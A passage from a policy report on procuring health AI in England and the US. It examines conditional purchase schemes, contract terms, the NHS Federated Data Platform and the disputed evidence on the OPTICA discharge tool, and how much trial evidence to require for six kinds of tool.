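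The FDA designed a pilot, TEMPO, for devices that companies want to supply through ACCESS. Selected companies can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data from real use and share it with the FDA. The agency planned to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

Payment by outcome gives these organisations a reason to drop a device that doesn't help. But meeting a target doesn't prove that the device caused the improvement, because people who joined after an unusually high blood pressure reading can have lower readings later through regression to the mean. Medicare can therefore reward an ineffective product unless it also compares participants with similar patients outside the scheme. The first full year of results cannot be available before the summer of 2027.

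| | NICE early-use assessment | German directory | ACCESS and TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier needs at the start | Plausible potential | Early data and a study plan | A place in the pilots |
| Who pays meanwhile | Any NHS body that chooses to | Statutory insurers | Medicare |
| Usual time limit | A fixed period, two years for fracture software | 12 months, or up to 24 with an extension | Set by the pilots |
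| Result of failure | No recommendation for routine use | Removal from the directory | Lower payment, or FDA enforcement |

The German scheme has the clearest consequence for failure. A trust or council can create something similar on a smaller scale because it controls its own payments.

### Writing the conditions into a contract

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Value based procurement for medical technology* (June 2026) gives NHS buyers standard questions and scoring criteria for judging the value of bids beyond the purchase price. They cover productivity, patients' experience and outcomes, staff experience and safety, the environment, and supply chain resilience.

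This is better than choosing the cheapest bid, but it also rewards suppliers for promising benefits. If a company wins extra points for claiming that its AI scribe will save 40 minutes a day, the contract should include that figure and a method for checking it. A losing bidder that more honestly estimated 15 minutes would have good reason to complain if nobody checked.

The buyer needs to measure the baseline before the supplier starts work, for long enough to cover busy and quiet months. For an AI scribe, this means logging the time staff spend on notes and checking a sample of notes for errors. The records need to continue in the same form afterwards, because a new definition of "delay" or "missed fracture" can make the figures improve even if the service has not.

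Performance thresholds have to allow for chance. A contract might require a sepsis alert to catch at least 60% of cases, but in a hospital with 25 cases a month, the monthly figure can vary by nearly 20 percentage points either way by chance. Pooling four months of cases halves that margin. NICE's standard 16 calls for a monitoring plan but leaves the buyer and supplier to set the threshold.

Hospitals need notice of updates even where the FDA has approved a change control plan in advance. A hospital could ask for 30 days' notice, a description of what changed and the right to run the new version in silent mode first. It also needs the right to stay on the old version, or to switch the tool off without paying, if the new version does worse. A supplier that serves hundreds of hospitals may refuse to maintain several versions for long, so a short overlap between versions is more realistic than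 a permanent right to keep the old one.

Evaluators need logs that record, for each alert, the software version, the data it used, the score, the time and what staff did next. The contract should give the buyer access to these logs, allow it to share them with an independent evaluator, and require the supplier to keep them until after the renewal decision. If material is deleted early for privacy reasons, as with Newcastle's recordings, the buyer can check a random sample first.

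### The trouble with payment by results

When a buyer links the fee to results, payment often depends on chance, even though a refund for a failed tool sounds like the simplest protection. Suppose a hospital has about 400 emergency calls on its wards each year and agrees to pay a bonus if an alert cuts them by 5%. Random variation alone would produce a fall that large about one year in four, so a useless alert has a fair chance of earning the bonus. A useful alert could also fail to earn it.

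Results-based fees can distort behaviour too. A scribe supplier that earns more for each minute saved has no reason to encourage doctors to check the drafts. A hospital alert might look better if staff recorded fewer deaths as preventable. Payment by results can still be useful, but the fee should probably depend mainly on things the supplier controls and the buyer can measure well, such as accuracy, reliability and prompt notice of faults. The buyer can then decide whether to renew the contract based on the effect on patients.

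When a purchase is conditional on later evidence, that evidence has to be ready before the buyer must decide whether to use the break clause. For example, if a two-year contract requires six months' notice to leave, the buyer must decide by month 18. If analysis takes two months and the board needs another month, data collection has to end by month 15. Installation and training take up the first three months, which leaves a year of useful data. A buyer that starts planning its evaluation in month 12 will have only three months of data.

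### What American federal agencies must do

Federal rules in the United States impose some of these duties on agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes many uses in health care. They must test a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it once it is in use and give people suitable ways to challenge its decisions. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. A second memorandum, on purchasing, directs agencies to protect their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and include contract terms for continued testing and monitoring.

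The power to stop a system is stronger than anything in NICE's framework, but it applies only to systems given the label, and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not give it to its two general chat tools. An agency also needs reports of harm before it can act on a threshold. In January 2026 the department's inspector general warned that the Veterans Health Administration had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks the chat tools posed to patients.

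The memoranda bind federal agencies, so a county hospital or a state Medicaid agency would have to put similar terms in its own contracts.

### A £330m contract and a late evaluation

The NHS Federated Data Platform shows what can happen when a buyer plans the purchase and the evaluation separately. The platform connects data that hospitals hold in different systems and provides tools for scheduling operations, checking waiting lists and planning discharges. It isn't mainly an AI product, but buyers of hospital AI face the same timing problem.

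NHS England awarded the Federated Data Platform contract in November 2023 to a consortium led by the American software company Palantir. It committed to three years from March 2024, with options to extend up to seven (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). It had to tell the supplier by December 2026 if it wanted to leave at the first break point, in early 2027.

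The platform spread quickly, and by the end of May 2026, 139 trusts were live and 137 were "reporting benefits", according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026). The second figure is weaker evidence of benefit than its label suggests. For the inpatient tool, NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* counts a trust if its teams actively use the product to manage care and contribute to at least one benefit measure, and some of those measures are counts of actions.

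Published figures include 993,477 people taken off waiting lists after checks with the platform's validation tool, some of whom had already been treated or had moved away. Removing them is useful, but some would have come off the list without the platform. Another figure, 111,589 additional patients treated in operating theatres, compares each trust with an earlier period, so it would also include patients treated by any extra surgeons the trust had hired since then.

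### Three answers about one discharge tool

The sharpest dispute is over OPTICA, a tool that shows hospital and social care staff what is delaying each patient's discharge. Analysts have used three methods to compare delay days, which are days that a patient spends in hospital after staff have declared them fit to leave.

| Analysis | Patients | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England, published | Stays of more than 7 days | The same trusts, 12 months before and after | 13.58% fewer delay days on average |
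| Health Foundation | All patients | Trusts with and without OPTICA | No meaningful difference |
| NHS England, unpublished | Long stays | Trusts with and without OPTICA | A fall of 14.1% to 14.9% with it, a rise of 2.9% to 3.5% without |

The second analysis became public in July 2026, when Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity, sent it to the Office for Statistics Regulation. It found that discharge performance at trusts with OPTICA had been improving slowly before they adopted the tool and continued to improve at about the same rate afterwards. The charity found that performance had become markedly worse at South Tyneside and Sunderland, which NHS England's website presented as a success with 37% fewer delay days for the longest stays. Dixon added that staff might still value the tool and that it might bring other benefits.

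Koopman (2026) revealed the third analysis in August in *NHS data counters claims*, a City AM article based on an internal report. NHS England argued that the charity had diluted the effect by including short stays, which OPTICA isn't primarily meant to shorten. The report also gave a 28% reduction for patients when staff had managed their discharge directly through the tool.

NHS England's point about short stays is fair, but can explain only part of the disagreement. If long stays accounted for 80% of all delay days, a 14% fall among them would still cut the total by about 11%, enough to notice across two dozen trusts. The charity would find almost no reduction only if long stays made up a much smaller share, or if the two analyses measured delays differently. Of NHS England's two comparisons, the internal one is more useful because it includes trusts without the tool. But trusts that adopted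 OPTICA early may also have been working harder on discharge in other ways, and the report is unpublished, so outsiders can't check it.

In a letter to Dixon, *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking*, the Office for Statistics Regulation said the contrasting claims about OPTICA were "leading to a confused picture" for the public, but it did not decide who was right. Its *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* records that NHS England added a sentence in June warning that its before-and-after figures could not show cause and effect. NHS England later agreed to display that warning more prominently, make clear that trusts write their own case studies, and consider comparisons with control groups. It also promised to make OPTICA a priority for its independent evaluation.

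### Why the evaluation can't settle it in time

In February 2026, NHS England awarded a contract to evaluate its Federated Data Platform (FDP), more than two years after it chose Palantir to supply the platform. According to Digital Health's *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (2026), the three-year evaluation contract is worth £700,000, which is about 0.2% of the £330m for the platform.

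Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), a draft that the evaluators may revise, describes a plan to evaluate OPTICA and the theatre scheduling tool first, then up to three more products. For each trust, the team will use an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before the tool was introduced and tests whether later results differ from it. This is better than comparing average results before and after, because an improvement that had already begun won't count as a benefit of the tool. Where the data allow, the team will also compare trusts that have a tool with similar trusts that don't.

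The evaluators will fix their analysis plan before they look at outcomes, and will include trusts where the rollout was slow. They will report staff time savings separately from cash savings. They also plan 35 to 40 interviews and a national survey of 60 to 80 people to find out what helped, what hindered and what was unexpected.

They acknowledge that this design can't prove cause and effect, and consider random allocation "neither feasible nor appropriate" for a platform already in operation. That is reasonable for the platform as a whole, since most trusts had it before the evaluators arrived, but less convincing for new tools. Only five trusts were using the platform's cancer tool in March 2026, so NHS England could still have randomised the order in which the next 40 received it.

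National policy is making comparisons harder, because each trust that joins the platform shrinks the comparison group. Cambridge University Hospitals explains that the planning framework for 2026 to 2029 requires all acute, community and mental health providers to use the platform. Because OPTICA came with the platform at no charge, the trust needed no business case of its own and did not formally appraise any alternatives.

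| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The platform contract begins |
| March 2026 | Planned start of the evaluation |
| December 2026 | Deadline for telling Palantir that the NHS will leave |
| Early 2027 | First break point |
| Second half of 2027 | The tender for a new contract begins |
| March 2029 | Palantir's extended contract ends |
| April 2029 | The evaluators deliver their final report |

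Ministers announced the extension on 16 November 2026. The health minister, James Frith, called it "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid depending too much on a single technology (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The new tender should take 18 months and end in the first half of 2029. The government could easily choose the next supplier before reading the final report on the current one.

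Even if the same three-year evaluation had started on the first day of the contract, it would have finished in March 2027, three months after the deadline for notice. NHS England needed the main results within about 30 months, which would have been possible for one or two tools if the original plan had included the evaluation. It can still repair some of the damage by publishing the findings on OPTICA and theatre scheduling before it writes the requirements for the new tender.

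### Leaving a tool that staff already use

According to *Palantir and the NHS*, by the campaign group EveryDoctor, the government gave continuity of care as its reason for the extension. Press reports said a review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) replies that the contract already obliges the company to support the NHS for up to 24 months after termination. Two years of support from March 2027 would end in March 2029, the same month as the extended contract. The NHS might therefore have needed Palantir until then whether or not ministers extended the contract, so the right to leave in 2027 was less useful than it appeared.

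Withdrawing a tool becomes harder as staff build their routines around it and the old spreadsheet, or the person who maintained it, disappears. Managers who announced a success are also reluctant to admit that the tool failed. Weak results may even lead to more investment. NHS England's *Measuring the impact* says that NHS England provides more training and targeted support if use or benefits decline. This is sensible the first time, because a good tool can fail through poor training, but a buyer also needs to decide when to stop trying.

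The time it takes to leave can decide whether early access was a good idea. Suppose a study will take two years. A tool that works brings a net benefit of *b* a year, one that doesn't work costs a net *c* a year, and the chance that it works is *p*. If a useless tool stays for *T* years in total, the expected gain from buying now instead of waiting for the study is

2*pb* − (1 − *p*)*cT*

If a tool has a 50% chance of working, costs £60,000 a year and brings benefits of £100,000 a year if it works, the result of buying now depends on how soon the hospital removes a failed tool. Over five years, the purchase gains an average of £40,000 if the hospital removes a failed tool promptly after two years, but loses an average of £50,000 if removal takes until the end of year five. It breaks even on average if removal takes three years and four months.

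Early access therefore suits tools that a buyer can switch off. If a trust cancels its AI scribes, doctors go back to typing notes, and if it removes fracture-detection software, they still read the X-rays. A platform that connects dozens of systems is harder to remove, and so is a formula for allocating care, as Arkansas found when it could not go back to relying on nurses' judgement.

Waiting has drawbacks too, as supporters of early access argue, and some evidence can come only from real use. For tools that are hard to remove, a buyer can start with a few sites, keep the old process running beside the new one, and wait for the results before expanding. It can also test removal, for instance by switching the tool off on one ward for a week. If the ward can't manage without it, the break clause needs a longer transition, and the buyer will know this before 100 other wards depend on the tool.

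## How much trial evidence to require before purchase

A conditional purchase lets a public buyer start with incomplete evidence, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to start. People in the English debate have taken four broad positions. They disagree more about what patients lose while waiting for a trial than about whether trials are useful.

### Four positions

The most demanding position is that AI tools should be treated much like medicines. *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, a BMJ editorial from summer 2026, lists what England has for medicines: regulatory approval, assessment by NICE, an expectation of randomised evidence before widespread adoption, and a clear separation of private and public interests. Expecting randomised evidence for AI as well would have delayed the NHS App's triage tool until a trial had reported.

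The best argument for this position is that sensible ideas often fail. Randomised trials did not detect faster cancer diagnosis when suspicious X-rays were moved up the queue, or more diagnoses of heart disease when GPs were given a stethoscope that detects it, though both effects had seemed obvious. Another argument is that the people who promote a tool often don't bear the consequences if it fails, which Sridharan, Peters and colleagues describe in *NHS TEST* as a "moral hazard" in NHS purchasing. They add that trusts start pilots for fear of missing out when a neighbouring trust has one.

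Most official bodies want evidence requirements to be proportionate to risk, an approach NICE's framework follows. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (uncorrected transcript, July 2026), the health minister Preet Kaur Gill says that "the evidence threshold has to be proportionate". The Tony Blair Institute's *The risk of standing still* argues that regulators should compare a new tool with the care people actually get, and set thresholds according to the type of technology and its use. Trials require money and staff, so it makes sense to save them for tools that could do serious harm.

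Sridharan and colleagues also match the evidence required to the scale of use. Their assessment scheme, written for NHS England's London region, awards a Gold certificate to tools ready for wide use and a Silver one to tools suitable for limited locations or workflows. Silver doesn't require full clinical trials. Gold requires randomised trials, large studies or "extensive NHS pilots", so a big pilot without a control group might earn the same certificate as a randomised trial. Nearly everyone can support proportionate evidence because they can do so without committing to a particular threshold.

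The Health Foundation, the charity that questioned the figures for the OPTICA discharge tool, wants tools to be evaluated rapidly while they are spreading. Its *Building new approaches to testing innovation that could transform health and care* describes existing methods as often too slow, too expensive and poorly suited to decisions about adoption in real time. In October, Ereira (2026) explained in *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* that the charity has been working on this with stakeholders. Its chief executive, Dixon (2026), writes in *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* that many local evaluations are weak and that there are often strong incentives to overclaim. Rapid evaluation is attractive because it studies the tool as ordinary staff use it and produces results before the buyer is fully committed.

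Two recent evaluations show how timing affects the evidence available to buyers. In February, *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) announced the first findings of a rapid evaluation of NHS scribes, five months before NHS England said it was accelerating their rollout. The evaluation reported in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026) had ten months, but hospitals installed the software late, so the researchers couldn't study anyone using it. They also had no time to interview patients or carers.

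Rapid evaluations can still use strong methods. The UCLA scribe trial, for example, was randomised and took only two months. Teams planning a study can use NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations*, which collects practical lessons from the independent evaluations in its AI award programme.

The least demanding position would let tools in early and monitor them closely. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June 2026 that regulators should weigh the risk of inaction against the risk of action. He expects the emphasis to shift from authorisation before sale to surveillance afterwards, because software keeps changing and, unlike a pill, can supply data on its own performance. Pritesh Mistry of The King's Fund told the same committee that month that some start-ups find British regulation more onerous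 than other countries' and launch elsewhere first, though he didn't know how often. However, there was little support for looser rules in the national commission's call for evidence, where 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

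The commission's proposal is stricter than "light entry" suggests. The MHRA's announcement of the report (2026) compares the proposal to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would first operate under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation if it performed well. Gill also wants assessment before deployment and monitoring after it.

Monitoring is a good way to detect a drop in a model's accuracy, but it often misses that an accurate model makes no difference. In the LungIMPACT trial, a dashboard for the X-ray software would have shown abnormal scans reaching radiologists sooner, but only the randomised comparison showed that patients waited just as long for a diagnosis as they did without it.

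### Harm, reversal, cost and delay

The case for requiring less trial evidence for software than for medicines depends on the assumption that software does less harm. According to Tallon, adverse drug reactions put 250,000 people in hospital in the UK each year and cost the NHS about £2.5bn. He gave no equivalent figure for software. Hospitals may never trace an injury to a program, and a fault in the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator went uncorrected for years.

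An AI scribe is probably less dangerous than most drugs, because a clinician reads the draft before signing it. But software repeats its mistakes, so one error can harm many more people than a nurse who misjudges one person's needs. In Arkansas, a coding error gave the wrong hours of care to hundreds of people with cerebral palsy. Buyers therefore can't assume that a tool is less dangerous than a drug if it makes decisions about people without an effective human check.

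Buying a tool that doesn't work leads to worse health overall, even if the tool is harmless, because the money could have paid for other care. At NICE's threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, £1m spent on useless software could have bought 29 to 40 years of healthy life. Arguments about how much evidence is proportionate usually count only the tool's direct risk to patients.

The option to withdraw a failed tool also offers less protection than supporters of early entry assume. Switching off the software may be easy, but that doesn't undo what has already happened. If a triage tool wrongly sends someone with chest pain to a pharmacy, cancelling the contract doesn't help them. A GP practice that lost its receptionists after adopting the tool can't reopen its phone lines straight away.

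Someone also has to pay for trials. A drug company pays because a good result leads to sales under a patent, and NICE can require the NHS to fund the drug. An alert's maker usually has no such guarantee, and a rival with similar software can cite the result for free. TechRound reports that connecting the computers alone can cost up to £3.5m per study. Requiring every supplier to fund its own trial would favour large companies, whatever the quality of their products. But if nobody runs the trial, the hospitals that buy ineffective tools bear the cost.

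Delay harms patients only if the tool works, which is what the trial is meant to find out. If a tool works, the trial may be a small part of the wait. At the Lords hearing in July, Lord Booth said that research findings can take nine to 16 years to reach routine NHS care. At an earlier session of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, Lord Drayson described bringing a blood glucose product for diabetes in pregnancy to the NHS. By his account, it had clear evidence of benefit, yet ten years after its invention only half of the patients could get it. He blamed trusts for each repeating the whole procurement process. He had a commercial interest at the time, but Ben Bridgewater of the Health Innovation Network said he agreed completely. Skipping a one-year trial would have done little to shorten that delay.

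Moving fast can also commit buyers to a tool on weak evidence. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* promises £20m to put chest X-ray AI in every English trust by 2029 and calls the technology "proven". The LungIMPACT trial found no improvement in diagnosis from reordering the X-ray queue, and it did not test whether the software helps radiologists find more tumours.

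### What information is worth

Decision theory gives a way to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistake. The expected value of perfect information is the most that a buyer should pay to learn the truth before deciding:

value of perfect information = average result if the buyer learns the truth first − average result of the best decision now

Suppose a tool would be used for five years. There is a 60% chance that it works and gains the NHS £10m, and a 40% chance that it fails and loses it £8m.

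- Buying now is worth 0.6 × £10m − 0.4 × £8m = £2.8m on average.
- A buyer who knew the truth first would buy only a tool that works, which is worth 0.6 × £10m = £6m.
- Perfect information is therefore worth £3.2m.

The £3.2m is the expected loss that the buyer would now avoid (40% of £8m). No study of this tool is worth more than that, and delay reduces the value. If the gains come evenly over the five years and the tool is obsolete after that, each year of waiting costs the buyer a 60% chance of a £2m gain, or £1.2m on average. The information is therefore worth £2m after a one-year wait and £0.8m after two. If the wait is longer than two years and eight months, the NHS would do better to buy without the information.

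Real studies are less reliable than this. Suppose a study misses a good tool 20% of the time and passes a bad one 5% of the time, and the buyer follows its verdict. The average result is then:

0.6 × 0.8 × £10m − 0.4 × 0.05 × £8m = £4.64m

That is £1.84m better than buying now. But the advantage falls to about £0.9m if the study takes a year, and disappears if it takes two, even if the study costs nothing. These figures are the best argument I know against requiring a trial of every tool before anyone uses it.

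They also depend heavily on the 60%, which is a guess. A buyer who puts the chance of success at 90% would value perfect information at only £0.8m, so an enthusiastic buyer will see little need for evidence. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) warns of a "significant risk of optimism bias" about AI in healthcare, especially about its ability to relieve staff shortages. An estimate from someone outside the project would be safer.

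Scale strengthens the case for a study. If the gains and losses above are the total for 100 trusts, each trust's share of the £3.2m is £32,000, which would cover a local accuracy test but not a trial. Together, the trusts could afford a trial costing £1.2m, as the stethoscope trial did, provided it gave a reliable answer within about 20 months. If the national stakes were ten times larger, the information would be worth up to £32m, while the trial would cost about the same.

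Lock-in and the option of a randomised rollout also matter. The next table uses the same tool and assumes that a year of careful comparison reveals the tool's true effect.

| Choice | Result if the tool works | Result if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everywhere and keep it for five years | £10m gain | £8m loss | £2.8m |
| Wait a year for a small trial, then decide | £8m gain | No loss | £4.8m |
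| Give it to a random half of sites for a year, then decide | £9m gain | £0.8m loss | £5.1m |
| Do the same, but the first half can't remove it | £9m gain | £4m loss | £3.8m |
| Buy everywhere and remove it after a year if it fails | £10m gain | £1.6m loss | £5.4m |

Buying everywhere with a right to leave gives the best result only if the buyer can tell when the tool has failed. Once every site has the tool, there are no sites left to compare with, so the buyer may never learn that it failed, and the result is then the £2.8m in the first row. A randomised rollout gives up about £0.3m on average in return for an answer the buyer can trust. If sites can't remove the tool, waiting for a small trial is better, at £4.8m compared with £3.8m for a randomised rollout.

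These sums add together gains and losses that fall on different people. A formula that saves a council £10m by cutting the care of 500 disabled people might show a net benefit, although none of the 500 agreed to the cuts. Tools that determine people's care therefore need a limit on harm to individuals as well as a good average result.

### A minimum for six kinds of tool

The standards proposed below follow from this reasoning, but no public body has adopted them. They are for regional or national purchases. A single hospital or council could start with less evidence, provided that it has the safety documents and sets an end date, and that the tool passes the local test.

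| Tool | Study design | Comparator | Main outcome | Local test | What triggers a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-office tool | Randomised rollout, or a comparison with similar departments | The current system | Money or staff hours released | One month beside the old system | The tool starts to affect which patients get seen |
| Ambient scribe | Randomised trial of at least two months, using system logs | Staff's usual way of writing notes | Time on notes, and serious errors per 100 notes | Staff check sample drafts against recordings, including varied accents | A new language model, or a new function such as suggesting diagnoses |
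| Risk alert | Trial that randomises wards or hospitals | Usual observation, including any existing warning score | Deaths or emergency transfers to intensive care | Silent mode until there are about 100 true cases | New patients, or a new action for staff to take |
| Diagnostic reader | Accuracy study, plus a randomised trial for screening, queue changes or replacing a reader | Clinicians reading as they do now | Missed disease and false alarms, or time to treatment if the claim is speed | A few hundred local images with known diagnoses | Less human review, or a new use |
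| Treatment tool | Trial that randomises patients | The care people would otherwise get, which may be a waiting list | Symptoms or daily functioning after at least six months | Share of the first 100 users who finish | A new condition or age group, or less human support |
| Tool that sets someone's care | Silent run on current cases, then a randomised trial of showing its advice to assessors | Experienced assessors without the tool | Unmet need, including the worst-affected tenth of people | Visits to those facing the largest cuts | A change to the formula, or a rise in successful appeals |

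The main objection to requiring a study of back-office tools is that it may cost more than the mistake it prevents. Shah, a conference speaker quoted in Healthcare Management's *Missing parts*, wants the NHS to stop "over evaluation" of useful tools that carry little risk. He is right about small purchases, and a trust could reasonably skip the study when it would cost more than the software.

Gill told the Lords that AI had contributed to a fall of nearly one-third in missed appointments at Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust, and that NHS England planned to extend it to many more trusts. The software picks out patients and offers them other bookings. Before expanding it nationally, the NHS could make those offers to a random half of the patients the software picks out and count who turns up, which might take only a few weeks.

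The proposal requires one trial per product. Makers of AI scribes will object that their products change every few months, so this requirement would protect established companies and keep better newcomers out. That would be a serious problem if every update needed another trial, but a hospital can test a new language model through random assignment within its own rollout. A supplier without a trial could enter through a randomised rollout at a few sites.

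Official claims about scribes show why the logs are necessary. At the July hearing, Gill cited trials at Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust suggesting a saving of about five minutes per patient. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, put the saving in emergency departments at 30% to 50% of a clinician's time. Both figures are far larger than the randomised trials found, and basing a national budget on them without logs and a control group would be unwise. Thompson thought that sparing clinicians from having to listen and type at once mattered more than the time saved.

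The NHS should recruit wards for trials of ward alerts and let hospitals use the alert inside the trial, because such a trial may be too big for any supplier to arrange. The earlier example needed 254 wards, so without this help critics could say that this row amounts to a ban. A trial that measures emergency transfers needs fewer wards than one that measures deaths, because transfers are more common. For a minor alert, a buyer might settle for a smaller trial of whether staff respond sooner, but should then refuse to pay a price based on lives saved.

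Critics could call the row on diagnostic readers too lenient. In an accuracy study, every tumour the software finds counts as a success, even one that would never have harmed anyone. Screening therefore needs a randomised trial with follow-up, since most people who attend are healthy. This matters less for a patient with a painful wrist and a possible fracture, because doctors already know that treating a fracture helps.

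A long waiting list for therapy makes it fairer to run a trial of an app, though it also makes refusing an unproven app seem cruel, since someone who has waited a year might well prefer it to nothing. If a service can offer the app to half the people waiting, a lottery is a decent way to choose them, and the other half lose nothing they would otherwise have had. The German directory suggests that companies will run such trials when a permanent listing depends on the result.

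The strongest objections to the last row are that randomising disabled people to different amounts of care would be wrong, and that no trial can settle how much care is enough. The proposed trial avoids the first objection by randomising assessors rather than care packages. Some assessors would see the tool's advice and others wouldn't, and nobody's hours of care would fall below their existing level during the trial. Researchers could then compare how many people each group of assessors left unable to wash, eat or go out.

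The second objection is valid, because elected politicians have to decide how much to spend, and a trial can only show who loses under a given budget. A supplier might add that human assessors have never passed a test like this, as the Tony Blair Institute's argument about the real-world status quo implies. That is a good reason to measure assessors' decisions as carefully as the tool's, which the comparator in the table would do.

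### Who should produce the evidence

Suppliers know their products best and should pay for accuracy studies, which are relatively cheap and specific to each product, but they shouldn't control the studies that public buyers use to decide whether to pay. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that company funding can influence which questions researchers ask and how they present the answers (summarised in Digital Watch, *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*). The institute wants more independent research on productivity, with results given as ranges instead of single headline numbers. For a scribe like the one in the UCLA trial, "between 23 and 78 seconds a visit" would be a more useful promise than "up to 2 or 3 minutes".

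Individual trusts aren't well placed to fill the gap. Sridharan and colleagues describe "perpetual piloting", in which hospitals repeatedly test the same kind of product in studies too small to be conclusive. Shah called for a central "one and done" evaluation that every trust could rely on, and said that current evaluations involved too few statisticians. Gill also told the Lords that she wanted to stop trusts repeating the same assessment.

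A single national evaluation could establish whether earlier treatment of sepsis saves lives, but the Epic model's accuracy varied so much between hospitals that each one needed its own check. National bodies could sensibly run the trials of effect, while each buyer, or a group of similar buyers, runs the local test. Das-Gupta and Begley propose national platforms with benchmark datasets to test algorithms independently. Buyers could use these to rule out poor products before any hospital spent time on them, although a good score on a national dataset wouldn't replace the local test.

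Shared systems can cut the cost of trials considerably. England is building one for screening, called AIR-SP, which links trusts to a single national system so that they don't have to be connected again for each study. TechRound reports that the health department expects it to save £2m to £3m on every multi-site study. The first study will involve nearly 700,000 women and test AI that looks for signs of cancer in breast tissue. A similar system for ward alerts could keep a group of hospitals ready to test new products and new versions of existing ones.

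One per cent of the £10bn technology programme would be £100m, enough for about 80 trials the size of the stethoscope trial. I would have the NHS pay for measuring patients' outcomes, because every buyer benefits from the answer, and have the supplier provide the software free during the trial. Both should agree at the start to publish the result whatever it is.

Councils need help even more than hospitals do. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a What Works Centre for AI in Public Services to produce and collect findings from pilots and evaluations. The institute also wants councils to specify the outcomes they expect when they buy transcription tools. In its summary of the institute's study of these tools, the care law group CASCAIDr reports that there is still no robust causal link between AI transcription and better outcomes. More than 100 councils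 have used the same note-taking product, and a well-planned comparison among 20 of them could have answered questions that separate pilots in each council could not.

What Works for Children's Social Care set an encouraging precedent by publishing the failure of its own predictive models. A new centre would mostly collect weak pilots if it only took those that councils had already designed, so it should have a say in the order in which sites get a tool. It might also struggle to publish bad results if it depended on a department that had already promised a national rollout, so it should have a legal right to publish without a minister's approval.

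Research rules may also discourage good evaluation. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), which oversees research approvals in England, has called for greater clarity about when work with AI counts as research. A trust that gives a new AI scribe to whichever departments ask first can treat the decision as ordinary management. If it chose the departments at random and compared the results, it might have to find out whether it needed research approval, even though its patients would face the same tool and risks. A short standard approval for randomised rollouts would remove that obstacle, at least for tools the NHS has already decided to introduce.
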